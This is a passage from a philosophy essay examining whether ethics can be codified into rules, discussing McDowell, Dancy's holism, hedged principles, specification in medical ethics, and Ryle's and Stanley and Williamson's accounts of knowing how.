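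The same puzzle arises for explicit moral rules. McGinn, in *Morality and the Skeptical Paradox*, imagines a man who keeps his promises until a certain time, then stops, and insists he is still following the same rule. It is hard to find anything in his past actions that proves him wrong. So people who live by "Keep your promises" depend on shared responses just as much as the coach does when she decides without a rule.

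### What the number series can prove

Adding 2 rests on shared responses, but "add 2" is a finite rule without exceptions. An argument that ethics is uncodifiable because moral judgement rests on shared responses would also imply, wrongly, that arithmetic is uncodifiable, and McDowell doesn't make it. He says that Wittgenstein's example gives no reason to doubt that a syllogism can explain each step of a number series. He also notes that mathematics has no hard cases, meaning disagreements that argument can't resolve, and calls this "a significant fact about mathematics".

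The example therefore allows for uncodifiability but doesn't establish it. It answers the objection that the coach's verdicts can't be consistent unless she can formulate a principle. Even verdicts based on a principle count as consistent only because people agree on what counts as going on in the same way, so her inability to formulate one doesn't show that she is guessing. But the example doesn't show that no principle exists, or that her verdicts are right.

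McDowell's answer is also less reassuring for ethics than for arithmetic. Nearly everyone writes 1002 after 1000, but well-brought-up people often disagree about hard moral cases. McDowell admits that in these cases the whirl of organism is "only partly shared". He thinks that if someone asks "Don't you see?" and the other person doesn't, the first can still argue, by redescribing the case to bring out what matters or by explaining the point of the disputed concept. Such arguments don't compel agreement as a proof does, but he insists that they are appeals to reason. This seems right, since critics and lawyers often persuade each other this way, but it doesn't settle who is right when persuasion fails.

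One of McDowell's footnotes supports uncodifiability better. He says there that any universal formula would contain terms that give rise to hard cases of their own. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether their brother's teasing is cruel. One proposes that teasing is cruel if it humiliates the victim, and they then disagree about whether the victim was humiliated or only embarrassed. This is claim (c), that nobody can apply the rules without judgement. As with the strawberries, it counts against codification only if untrained people lack that judgement. That is more plausible for humiliation than for ripeness, given how badly people in Ickes's experiments guessed what others were feeling.

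McDowell also appeals to how children learn. Parents show a child what to do in a few cases and talk a little about why, and the child then acts well in new situations. If kindness were knowledge of a formula, he says, the child would have to guess the formula from so little teaching, which would be even more remarkable. But children also learn the rules of grammar from examples, so learning from examples is weak evidence against a hidden formula, as it was with Benner's nurses.

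### Missing the party

McDowell still has to explain how a virtuous person decides what to do without a code. His example is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. She seems to do this because she cares about her friends' welfare and has noticed that this friend is in trouble and "open to being comforted". McDowell calls this the core explanation. It makes her motive completely intelligible, but it would be equally true if she had gone to her friend while thinking she shouldn't, perhaps because the party was for her mother's seventieth birthday and she had promised to make a speech. To see her act as virtuous, we also need to know why this concern, rather than another, moved her.

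McDowell answers that question by appealing to salience, the way one fact stands out to a person as the one to act on. He rejects ranking her concerns in advance, because such a ranking would be a code. This applies whether she always puts friends in trouble above parties and promises to her mother above both, or has a different ranking for each type of situation. Several facts might have moved her that evening: her friend was in trouble, the host had cooked for twelve, and an old colleague she wanted to see was in town for one night. She saw her friend's trouble as the salient fact, and this engaged her concern for her friends. Her conception of how to live is evident in which facts stand out to her from one occasion to the next.

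McDowell explains the woman's action in two stages. In the first, she applies her understanding of how to live to everything relevant, including how bad the trouble is and how much the party matters, and one fact stands out. In the second, that fact and the matching concern lead her to act. So he can say that the party counts for nothing once she has seen what to do, even though its importance affected what she saw.

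Salience may seem only a name for what needed explaining, whereas a ranking would at least let us predict what the woman will do next week. McDowell's answer is that we understand her when we share her way of seeing situations, or can at least comprehend it. This is true to life, since her close friends can probably guess which parties she would miss but could not produce a ranking. But if she is that predictable, a patient observer might find a pattern and write it down. McDowell can't use salience to rule this out, because he rejects rankings on the ground that ethics can't be codified. His account describes how a good person could decide if there were no code, but it gives no further reason to think that there isn't one.

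### Judgement and principles

Immanuel Kant noticed long before Wittgenstein that rules alone are not enough. His *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) contains the regress that the bread recipe illustrated, in which any rule for applying a rule itself takes judgement to apply. Dunn explains in *Reflections of Reason* that Kant stops the regress with the power of judgement, which Kant calls "a special talent that cannot be taught but only practiced". A doctor can know everything in the textbook about typhoid and still fail to recognise it in a patient. The regress matters most in cases like this, where recognition is difficult, whereas Wittgenstein's puzzle arises even for an easy sum.

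Kant nevertheless based his ethics on principles, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill uses his regress to defend them. In *From Principles to Practice*, she argues that principles were never meant to be algorithms, which are procedures that a person can carry out without insight. She writes in the Judicial Power Project's *Past, Present and Future* that "there are no algorithms for judgement", because rules, laws and principles always leave something to judgement. If this is true of every principle, including those people follow successfully every day, it can't be an objection to moral principles in particular.

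O'Neill adds that nobody applies just one principle. A shopper deciding whether to buy margarine also considers what she can afford, what her husband likes to eat and the rule against stealing. Someone breaking bad news has to be honest, avoid crushing the hearer's confidence, and avoid using so many euphemisms that the hearer misses the message. Each requirement leaves many options open, but few options satisfy all three, though O'Neill doesn't claim that only one will. Narrowing the options would not have been enough for Ruth, who also needed to notice that Sam wasn't hearing any kindness in what she said.

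O'Neill argues that McDowell and his allies describe the wrong kind of judgement. Reading a situation correctly, she says, is what a spectator does, because the situation already exists, whereas someone deciding what to do is judging an act that doesn't exist yet. She makes a similar distinction in law between a judge reaching a verdict on what the defendant did and a judge deciding what sentence to pass. Samuel Fleischacker replies in his review of the book that people who read situations well imagine their own possible acts as part of the scene. Someone who has to break bad news imagines different ways of saying it and considers whether each would make them seem tactful or boorish. This reply succeeds, and McDowell's party example already supports it, since the woman sees her friend's trouble as a reason to go to her.

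Fleischacker also thinks that McDowell rejects only algorithmic moral thinking, which O'Neill rejects too. They still disagree mainly about whether good judgement works within limits set by principles. Neither side has a full theory of judgement. O'Neill says in *Universalism and particularism* that people who rely on judgement alone and people who combine it with principles have both found it difficult to explain how judgement works.

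In *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, R. Jay Wallace (1991) defends principles in a similar way, directly against McDowell. He objects that McDowell's talk of applying rules mechanically is a caricature. A Kantian has to identify the policy behind a proposed act, ask whether everyone could adopt it, and then work out what would really be kind in this situation and this culture, and none of these steps is mechanical. Wallace also discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that moral people want to act in ways they could justify to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Principles like these set moral limits on how people pursue their own aims and are not meant to describe the whole of a good life. Wallace sees no general reason why people could not state those limits.

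The best reply to Wallace's objection is that a principle can be true and general but useless to someone who lacks a kind person's competence, and so not codify what the kind person knows. If Kate complains about losing her place to Joan, the coach applying Scanlon's principle has to ask whether the complaint is reasonable, and a coach who can answer that hardly needs the principle. Wallace himself says that a person told to be kind won't get very far without judgement and imagination. His objection works better against McDowell's stronger statement that a virtuous person knows what to do "not by applying universal principles" but by being a certain kind of person, since someone could be that kind of person and also apply universal principles.

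### When good judges disagree

Wallace also asks what McDowell's virtuous person would be like. She can't rely on hunches alone, because we expect people to defend their decisions. Suppose a driver stops one evening to help a stranger push his car out of a snowbank, but on another evening drives past a stranger in the same trouble because she is taking an injured friend to hospital. She should be able to explain the difference, even if she can't state a rule that covers every such case. Wallace compares the virtuous person to a wine connoisseur, who can say what is good about a particular bottle without having a formula for good wine.

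But we credit connoisseurs with knowledge only if they largely agree. Wallace argues that people in modern societies disagree too much about what virtue requires, for instance about how much to give to charity. If McDowell limited his account to communities whose members agree, Wallace says, virtue would have no more claim on outsiders than an appreciation of twelve-tone music or televised darts. He thinks general principles would be a better framework for settling disagreements and might offer reasons anyone could grasp.

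But people also disagree about principles and about what someone could reasonably reject. Two people who argue for hours over utilitarianism may both stop at the snowbank. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* suggests another reply, that practical wisdom stays constant while ethical outlooks vary. This would help McDowell only if we could recognise practical wisdom in people whose outlook we don't share. McDowell doubts that every moral question has one right answer and thinks that ethical reality is "immensely difficult to see clearly", so he would expect good people to disagree. Their disagreement is therefore compatible with his claim that there is something to know, but it makes it harder to tell who knows it.

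Wallace's worry about outsiders is easier to answer. A swimmer who loses her place deserves a reason she can understand without the coach's experience. The coach can often give one, such as "Kate was winning when she stopped to help".

### Rules that always count and rules with exceptions

Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu objects that McDowell reaches his conclusion only because he starts from a special conception of virtue. Birondo and Braun's *Introduction* to the book containing Tsu's essay lists the four conceptions he distinguishes. On the absolute conception, virtuous people act on one or more principles that have no exceptions. On the pro tanto conception, each rule always counts, but other rules can outweigh it. On the prima facie conception, rules are rough guides with many exceptions, and on the particularist conception there are not even rough guides. Tsu argues that McDowell's view of virtue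 fits only the prima facie and particularist conceptions, and that virtue might well be codifiable on the other two, which he finds more attractive.

Under the pro tanto conception, the rules don't settle conflicts between them. The coach could have one rule about sparing people's feelings and another about respecting their rights. When the two conflict, "it takes practical wisdom or judgment to determine which rule 'outweighs' which", as Tsu writes in a passage Kawall quotes in a review of *Virtue's Reasons*. But McDowell says nobody can write down how to choose between concerns. A list of pro tanto rules would therefore codify what the coach has to consider but not how she decides.

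The absolute conception is harder to dismiss. Tsu points out that people can use judgement in applying an exceptionless principle, and the reply to Wallace works against principles of that kind. But some absolute rules take little judgement to apply. In *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, Jeremy Reid lists many acts that he thinks no virtuous person would do, from genocide and child abuse to plagiarism, jumping queues and singing along at the opera. Almost anyone can follow some of these rules, such as the one against singing along at the opera, so part of what good people know seems codifiable. Reid argues that following rules is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, and he accepts that no rule explains why some right acts are right. McDowell can agree, since a coach who obeyed every prohibition on Reid's list still might not know whom to pick.

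Kawall also points out that many of Tsu's criticisms of the prima facie and particularist conceptions depend on features of McDowell's own view that other defenders of uncodifiability need not accept. Tsu is still right that McDowell never shows the absolute conception to be false. Someone who believes in a single exceptionless principle, and thinks ordinary people can apply it, will find little in *Virtue and Reason* to change their mind.

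Jagannathan (2017), in *The Labors of Wisdom*, defends rules that have exceptions. He accuses McDowell of offering a false choice between no genuine moral rules and a rigid rulebook. He argues that experienced people know many generalisations that are mostly true and use them to work out what to do. For example, a gift need not be perfect to be given well. A man who has spent an hour in a shop worrying about his sister's birthday might remember this and settle on a scarf. When experience gives no guidance, a wise person relies on a deeper understanding of what is worthwhile about generosity or courage.

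Jagannathan also thinks that McDowell confuses two things that people call rules. A description of regular behaviour, such as "He usually buys his sister a scarf", comes after the behaviour and sets no standard for it. A precept, such as the one about gifts, can guide a person who thinks with it, without operating like clockwork in his head. Jagannathan therefore thinks that McDowell's attack on the clockwork picture doesn't count against precepts.

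McDowell could accept nearly all of this. He says that generalisations about how to live will be "approximate at best", which allows for approximate ones, and that general considerations can lead someone to see a case correctly. He also does not treat every rule as a mere description, since he accepts that people who continue the series know how to extend it and that this knowledge explains what they write. He denies only that a finite set of precepts could settle every case without judgement. Jagannathan denies this too, because he thinks applying one's experience takes careful discernment.

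But Jagannathan is right that McDowell gives general knowledge a very small role in a good person's thinking. The man in the shop had been looking at the scarf for an hour, and remembering a precept helped him decide that it would do when looking alone had not.

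## Whether the same fact can count differently in different situations

A pro tanto rule works only if the fact it mentions counts the same way in every case. If the fact that a joke would cheer a man up is a reason to tell it on Monday, it must also be a reason on Tuesday, even if another reason outweighs it then. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, instead argues for the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that favours an act in one case may make no difference in another and may count against the act in a third.

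Suppose that on the walk to the station Anna remembers something rude that Ben's father once said to a traffic warden. Ben would laugh if she mentioned it. If he is trudging along in silence, that is a reason to mention it. If he has just started to say that he hasn't told his mother, it is a reason not to, because a laugh would let him drop the subject. If he is so tense that he would laugh at anything, it probably doesn't matter that he would laugh at this.

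Holists sort the facts in a case like this by the difference they make:

- A favourer counts in favour of an act. Here it is the fact that the story would make Ben laugh.
- An enabler doesn't favour the act itself, but the favourer wouldn't count without it. Ben would be laughing because he found the story funny, not because he was tense.
- An intensifier makes a favourer count for more. Nobody has made Ben laugh all week.
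- A defeater stops a favourer from counting at all. The story might be cruel about Ben's mother.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge also use a funny remark to explain these roles in *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). They stress that a defeated reason differs from an outweighed one. Anna would still lose something by not telling the story if its cruelty only outweighed the laugh, but she would lose nothing if the cruelty defeated the laugh. She keeps quiet either way, so it can be hard to tell from what people do whether holism is true.

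### Dancy's examples

Dancy's clearest example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I know that a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue, and no reason at all to think it is red. Reasons for action can vary too. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but may count in favour for someone who wants to protest against a law that interferes with people's private lives. Dancy sees no reason why moral reasons should work differently, especially since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones.

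The colour example is convincing, but it creates only a presumption that the same is true in ethics. Chappell finds the moral examples weak. People who bluff in the board game Contraband aren't really lying, so the game doesn't show that lying is sometimes harmless. And the fact that an act would involve torturing a baby never counts in its favour.

The point about torture would refute the claim that every reason actually varies. In *Moral Generalism*, Väyrynen (2006) defines holism more carefully, as only the claim that nothing about being a reason guarantees that a fact will always count in the same way. This allows that torture might always count against an act because of what torture is. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity discusses the weaker view that some considerations vary and others don't, and argues that its defenders can't appeal to holism about all reasons. On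 Väyrynen's definition they can, but holism then tells us little about whether any particular reason varies.

### Ross's duties and larger reasons

W. D. Ross, author of *The Right and the Good* (1930), thought that a few basic reasons never vary. He listed duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, repay what others have done for us, be just, do good, improve oneself and avoid harming others. Furlan (2024) explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that each of these duties always counts, and that exceptions to one arise only when another outweighs it. Ross called them prima facie duties. Brad Hooker prefers "pro tanto", because "prima facie" suggests a reason that might vanish on a closer look.

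Ross could say that Anna's basic reason is to do Ben good, not to make him laugh. A laugh then counts for or against telling the story depending on whether it would do him good. In a similar case of Dancy's, the fact that his son Hugh is expecting him in London gives him a reason to go only if it connects with something more basic, such as a promise. This reply deals with many of the usual examples of varying reasons, so holists need examples in which a basic reason varies.

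Dancy offers examples of facts that seem to lose their usual moral force. If I promise not to keep my next three promises, it is unclear whether my next promise gives me any reason to keep it. It would be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow, but Dancy thinks that this is no reason to do it. Ross could answer that it is a very small reason that is massively outweighed. It is hard to see what would settle this, since neither philosopher would wipe the torturer's brow.

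Dancy has a better objection to how Ross claims to know that his duties are constant. Ross thought that once we see a feature counting in one case, we can grasp that it counts everywhere. The natural way to check this is to ask how the feature would count if nothing else mattered. Dancy compares this to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match with no other players on the pitch. The comparison is fair, because kindness is never an act's only feature. But the objection shows only that Ross hasn't proved his duties are constant.

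Other generalists reply that holists describe reasons incompletely. If a promise made under threat gives no reason to keep it, they say, the reason was never just "I promised" but "I promised, freely, while sane, to do something that isn't immoral". Holists answer that this confuses a reason with the conditions it depends on. Väyrynen illustrates their point with plants, which grow because they have water, light and nutrients. A hard frost would have stopped them growing, but the absence of frost isn't part of what makes them grow. Similarly, people drive a friend to the airport because they promised to, not because nobody forced them to promise.

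Holists seem right about how we ordinarily talk about reasons, but this hardly affects whether anyone could codify ethics. A rulebook could list "no threats" as part of the reason or as a condition on it without changing the book's length. It matters much more whether the list of conditions ends. Dancy says that adding conditions "has no obvious stopping point", but he allows that a generalist might reach a reason to which nobody can think of a counterexample.

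### Why holism is not enough

Dancy once wrote that if holism is true, "the prospects for substantial moral principles look bleak". On this view, a principle picks out a feature that always counts the same way, but reasons can count differently in different situations, so moral judgement can't depend on principles.

A fact can count differently in different situations and still follow a rule, because the way it varies may itself be regular. In blackjack, a ten is the best card for a player holding 11, since it makes exactly 21, but it makes a player holding 16 go over 21 and lose. The rules that determine both results, and those of every other hand, fit on one page.

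McKeever and Ridge make the same point about ethics, using Kant as their example. Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, and otherwise counts for nothing. On this reading, happiness varies as a reason in the way holists describe, even though Kant firmly believed in moral principles.

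Dancy replies that if reasons don't have to follow a regular pattern, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same thing as being pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that malicious pleasures don't count as good. The blackjack rules aren't an accident either, because the aim of getting close to 21 explains why a ten helps one player and hurts another. To get from holism to particularism, Dancy would have to show that nothing similar explains when moral reasons vary.

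Selim Berker raised a different problem in 2007 for particularists, who tend to think that no finite formula could take all the reasons in a situation and produce the right verdict. He argues that we understand what it means for a fact to count in favour of an act only because we have some idea of how it combines with other facts. Particularists must therefore either accept such a formula, and with it exceptionless principles, or leave "counts in favour" unexplained. They could reply that reasons combine predictably in familiar cases and unpredictably in strange ones, but they would then be conceding that rules cover much of ordinary morality.

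### Principles with exceptions built in

Väyrynen accepts holism for the sake of argument and uses it to defend principles. When a fact is a reason, he points out, we can ask why it is one, and he calls the answer the reason's normative basis. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, he compares two simple theories of why we shouldn't lie. On one, lying is wrong because it undermines useful practices such as trusting people's word; on the other, because the listener is owed the truth. Each theory predicts its own exceptions. In the game Diplomacy, which is no fun unless the players lie, a lie may do no damage to trust outside the game, and the players have agreed to be lied to. A member of a death squad who wants to know where someone's daughter is hiding has no right to the truth.

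"Lying is wrong" can be true and explain why particular lies are wrong, even though it has exceptions. Väyrynen calls such principles hedged. They apply wherever their basis is present, and cases where it is missing are genuine exceptions. A hedged principle for Anna might be that making a friend laugh is a reason to tell a story when, and because, the laugh would do the friend good. This covers the tense laugh, the laugh that lets Ben change the subject, and cases nobody has thought of yet.

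Hedged principles weaken the case for claim (b), that no finite set of rules covers every case, because a short hedge can cover an endless list of exceptions. They also explain why reasons vary, which *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010) says particularists have been unable to explain. But Anna still has to judge whether a laugh would do Ben good. A hedge is also only as clear as the explanation behind it, since people who disagree about why lying is wrong will disagree about which lies are exceptions.

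Other hedges are vaguer. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests that "Lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", where "that's it" means that no other principle takes over. Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest that lying is wrong in normal conditions. Furlan objects that clauses about normal conditions are too vague to guide anyone. This objection is reasonable for "normal" but weaker for Väyrynen's version, since someone can at least start to answer "Does this person have a right to know?"

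### Trusting a particularist

Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, accepts that particularism is attractive because the best decisions often seem to come from sensitive people who look closely at the details, and because attempts to rank moral rules strictly have failed. But he worries about living with people who have given up on rules. Suppose Anna promises to drive Ben to the hospital at six the next morning. If she thinks a promise might count for nothing, depending on the circumstances that morning, Ben may doubt that she will come and prefer to book a taxi.

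Dancy answers that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. This is plausible among friends. Ben trusts Anna because he has known her since school, and he has probably never asked whether she has principles. It is less plausible among strangers, who don't know each other's characters and need something else to rely on. However, McKeever and Ridge point out that generalists who accept hedged principles have a similar problem, because they have to show that hedged principles and judgement together make people more predictable than judgement alone.

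Rules may also help people who are tempted to make exceptions for themselves. Anna can decide to keep her promises before she is tempted to stay in bed. Dancy advises anyone who might be making excuses to look at the case again, as hard as they can. McKeever and Ridge report that generalists find this unrealistic. The generalists have a point, since people who are fooling themselves often look hard and find what they wanted. This gives us a reason to want rules, but it doesn't show that a complete set exists.

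### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have an argument that there must be something for moral rules to describe. They begin *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) with someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and changes her mind. Later she finds out that many more people died as a result, and she changes it back. Her moral verdict depends on ordinary facts that she could describe without using any moral words. The argument goes roughly like this:

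1. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.
2. People learn words such as "right" and "cruel" from a finite number of examples.
3. They go on to apply these words to new cases, and other people understand them.
4. They couldn't do this if the examples had no non-moral pattern in common.
5. So there is a pattern that connects right acts, and people have learned it.

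Philosophers call the first premise supervenience, and nearly everyone in this dispute accepts it. The fourth premise is the controversial one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith grant that a pattern can be hard to state. Few people can say what all games have in common, but we can recognise a new game, which shows that we have picked up on something.

McDowell suggests one way to resist the fourth premise. Perhaps kind acts form a group only from the point of view of someone who cares about what kind people care about. To anyone else they would seem unrelated, and no list of examples described in neutral terms would tell an outsider which other acts were kind. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of the moral. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that we justify our verdicts by pointing to ordinary similarities and differences between cases, so it would be odd if kind acts shared only our response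 to them. McKeever and Ridge add that even if the meaning of "kind" might not reveal any non-moral pattern, someone who knew which acts were kind could still discover one. McDowell would need more than an argument about meanings to rule that out.

A better reply is that there is a pattern, but nobody could state it in usable terms. Most people can recognise a close friend's voice after a word or two on the telephone, but they couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. An engineer might specify the sound exactly, but the stranger couldn't use the specification while listening. Furlan also thinks there is a pattern nobody can codify, but his comparison is less helpful. He says moral patterns may be like the blackness of crows, which holds for nearly all crows but might fail for the next one. That shows how a pattern can have exceptions, but it doesn't explain why nobody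 could list them.

In his account of moral learning, Dancy compares knowing what cruelty is to knowing how to use the word "and". The word has one use in "two and two make four" and another in "And what do you think you're doing?", said to a child who should be in bed. Competent speakers know a range of uses and can cope with new ones, although Dancy thinks the uses have no common core. A generalist could point out that dictionaries list the uses of "and" quite successfully. But a learner who has studied the entry will still misuse the word for a while, so the comparison supports both sides.

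McKeever and Ridge go further than Jackson, Pettit and Smith. They argue that if a wise person can reliably judge new cases of every kind, there must be a finite number of basic reasons, enablers and defeaters that work in regular ways. Some critics reply that real people are less wise than that. Leibowitz, for example, thinks that moral skill can range widely and still fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. This seems true, but it weakens the case for claim (b), because skill that fails in such circumstances isn't evidence of knowledge that goes beyond every finite set of rules.

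### How detailed a rule can be

Chappell thinks there is little left to dispute. If every reason amounts to a rule for exactly similar circumstances, particularists believe in rules too, and they differ from generalists only about how specific the rules are. Chappell is also unimpressed by Dancy's more cautious claim that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. It may be possible to judge without them, but that doesn't make it a good way to judge. Judging well often involves considering how principles apply, as when someone thinks "I promised to be there, but this is an emergency".

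Both sides usually refuse to count the most fine-grained rules as principles. If Anna was right to wait, a rule that described Ben's evening completely, down to the colour of the menu, and ended with "in these circumstances, wait" would be true. But it would include many irrelevant details and explain nothing. Chappell is right that the difference is one of degree, but the degree matters to anyone writing a rulebook. Codifying ethics would require rules somewhere between "Be kind", which is too coarse to tell Anna what to do, and the complete description, which is too fine to apply to anyone else.

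In medical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress base their widely used textbook on four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. These are too broad to settle many cases, and they often conflict. The philosopher Henry Richardson therefore proposed specification, or narrowing a principle by adding clauses about what to do, when, how, and to whom. Anyone who follows the narrower rule must still be following the original one. For example, "respect autonomy" can become a rule to respect patients' autonomy by following their advance directives, the treatment instructions they gave while competent, once they can no longer decide for themselves.

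Suppose a retired teacher left a directive refusing antibiotics if she ever developed severe dementia. She now has severe dementia but enjoys her meals and the garden, and she catches pneumonia. Under the specified rule, her doctors should withhold the antibiotics. They might think this is wrong and add "unless the patient is now enjoying life". Then her daughter explains that her mother had watched her own father live contentedly with dementia for years, and wrote the directive because she dreaded living that way. The doctors now need to add another clause or remove the last one.

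Furlan argues that specification can't be completed, because the number of possible combinations of facts is probably infinite and no finite principle could take account of every one. This argument fails as it stands, because a short rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the rule for sorting whole numbers into odd and even does. Furlan needs the further claim that the facts combine too irregularly for any short rule. Holism doesn't establish that, since the value of an ace in blackjack depends on the rest of the hand but still follows a short rule.

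Furlan's objections about usefulness are stronger. If the clauses multiply, the rules will resemble the American tax code, and doctors will need judgement to find the clause that applies. Beauchamp and Childress can reply that specification needn't be complete. They accept that it will stop somewhere and leave some dilemmas unsolved. Furlan thinks that once people start trying to close the gap between principles and cases, they have no good place to stop. But a hospital can stop when its rule handles most of its patients well, and a rule about advance directives is useful even if it doesn't settle the teacher's case.

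Furlan also discusses the objection that specification depends on a prior decision about which principle matters more. When the doctors add "unless the patient is now enjoying life", they have already decided that her present happiness should prevail over her earlier wishes. The clause records their judgement and may help the next doctor, but it didn't help these doctors reach that judgement.

### Which reading survives

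Holism directly supports only claim (a), that every rule has exceptions, and only for simple rules such as "Make your friends laugh". This isn't enough to rule out codification. Claim (b) may still be true. Holton, for instance, has explored the possibility that some principle explains each moral truth, although no finite set of principles explains them all. But holism doesn't establish claim (b), and a short hedged principle can allow for exceptions that nobody has listed.

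Claim (c), that nobody can apply the rules without judgement that is not itself a rule, is the best supported. Someone has to see whether a hedged principle's basis is present, or that a specified principle's latest clause gives the wrong answer. This need for judgement rules out codification only where untrained people lack it, which is more likely with Ben than with a promise to return a book. Holism neither supports nor undermines claim (d), because a complete account of when a laugh would help Ben might or might not enable its reader to help him.

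## Knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it

A reader could memorise a complete account of when a laugh would help Ben and still tell the story so badly that he didn't laugh. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought every skill has a gap like this. He wrote that no set of truths would make a stupid player clever the moment he heard them. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that people act intelligently by first considering some truth about how to act and then applying it.

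### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued that if the legend were true, nobody could act intelligently at all. Philosophers disagree about the exact form of his argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, but it runs roughly like this:

1. To do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is also something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
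3. Considering it stupidly won't make the next act intelligent.
4. So the person must first consider a second proposition, about how to consider the first, and then a third, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can do that, yet people do act intelligently. So the first premise is false.

Suppose Anna had to consult a maxim before speaking to Ben. She knows many, including "Don't press someone who looks cornered" and "Don't leave a friend alone with bad news". It would be stupid to consult the wrong one, so she would first need to consult another maxim to choose between them, and so on. Ryle's regress concerns the acts of thinking that supposedly come before every intelligent act, whereas Kant's concerned rules for applying rules.

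The philosopher Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that people can use what they know without considering it. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door while thinking about lunch. They know that this opens the door, and they act on that knowledge automatically. Ginet rejects the first premise, as Ryle wanted, but this leaves open whether knowing how to open the door is just knowing a fact about doors.

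Ryle may not have wanted to prove more than that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney argues that he used "knowing that" in a special sense, for consulting recipes, maps and other instructions. In ordinary speech, "knowing how" and "knowing that" often mean the same thing. Tanney's puppy has learned to sit on command, and we can say either that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows he should. If she is right, much of the recent debate is about a question Ryle never asked. His point still matters for ethics because it means a person can act well without applying instructions.

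Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 in a form that Ginet's reply doesn't answer. A person can use knowledge intelligently or unintelligently without stopping to consider it, for example by acting on a maxim that fits the situation rather than one that doesn't. If this takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of a further fact, then the person has to use that fact intelligently too, and so on. Intellectualists, who think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, can answer that Anna's choice of maxim is evidence of her know-how without being guided by it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. But this doesn't explain how she chooses the right maxim, which is a large part of what makes her good at helping. In a related objection, Ellen Fridland argues in *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013) that intellectualists can't adequately explain skilled action by saying that automatic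 mechanisms stop the regress.

### Knowing that this is a way to do it

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, the best-known modern intellectualists, began their 2001 argument with grammar. "Hannah knows where to find a nickel" is true if there is some place that Hannah knows to be a place to find one. Similarly, they argue, "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" is true if there is some way of riding that Hannah knows to be a way for her to ride.

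This condition seems too easy to meet. A swimming instructor can point to someone doing the crawl and tell a beginner, "That is a way you could swim." The beginner believes the instructor and now knows that this is a way to swim, but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that Hannah must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Roughly, she must think of the way of riding as someone who can ride does, and not just as a spectator does.

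The grammatical argument is weak on its own. Löwenstein (2011), in *Knowledge-How, Linguistic Intellectualism, and Ryle's Return*, repeats Ian Rumfitt's objection that other languages work differently. The French for "he knows how to swim" is *il sait nager*, literally "he knows to swim", with no "how". Stanley replies that the French sentence has a hidden "how", but this is harder to believe of Russian, whose separate verb for knowing how never introduces a question. Löwenstein adds that "Tom knows what it is like to be a bat" has the same grammar as the sentence about the nickel, but Tom needs acquaintance with being a bat. Alva Noë objects in *Troubles with intellectualism* that knowing how can be a form of knowledge without being knowledge of facts, just as dogs can be mammals without being cats.

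A better argument for intellectualism comes from what people do on purpose. Katherine Hawley imagines Susie, who smokes in order to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but her unconscious tapping on the packet annoys him. Susie succeeds every time she tries, yet she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him. A man might likewise believe that his advice cheers people up when they are actually pleased to see his dog. He cheers them up reliably, but he will fail on the day he leaves the dog at home. Neither he nor Susie knows why they succeed, so know-how seems to include at least some knowledge of facts.

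Critics of Stanley and Williamson mostly attack the practical mode of presentation. Some find it obscure, and others suspect it is know-how under another name. Stanley later suggested doing without it. He said the beginner knows only that she could swim that way after training, whereas a swimmer knows that she could do it in her present physical state. Ephraim Glick answered with the case of Mary, a good swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims. She watches a film of herself swimming the day before and learns that her body can still do this, but she would drown if thrown into the pool. In *Practical modes of presentation* (2015), Glick argues that practical modes don't solve the problem either.

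Carlotta Pavese tries to explain what it is to think of a task practically by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps that a particular machine can carry out. On her account, thinking of a task practically means breaking it into steps one can already perform, so anyone who thinks of swimming this way can swim.

Evidence from memory loss gives some support to both sides. After brain surgery for epilepsy, a patient known as HM could no longer form new memories of facts or events. Over ten trials he still got better at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror, although he learned no new facts about tracing that he could remember. However, he couldn't start each trial until someone told him what the task was.

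The two sides still disagree, but less than they used to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now think that know-how is simply ability, and many intellectualists accept that skilled movement involves more than knowing facts a person could recite. Stanley and Williamson themselves said in 2017 that a skill is a disposition to acquire knowledge as the situation changes, rather than a stock of knowledge. In *Knowing how to*, Navarro (2021) thinks that any account has to adequately explain both skill and rationality, and that it is hard to do both.

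### Lowering one's voice

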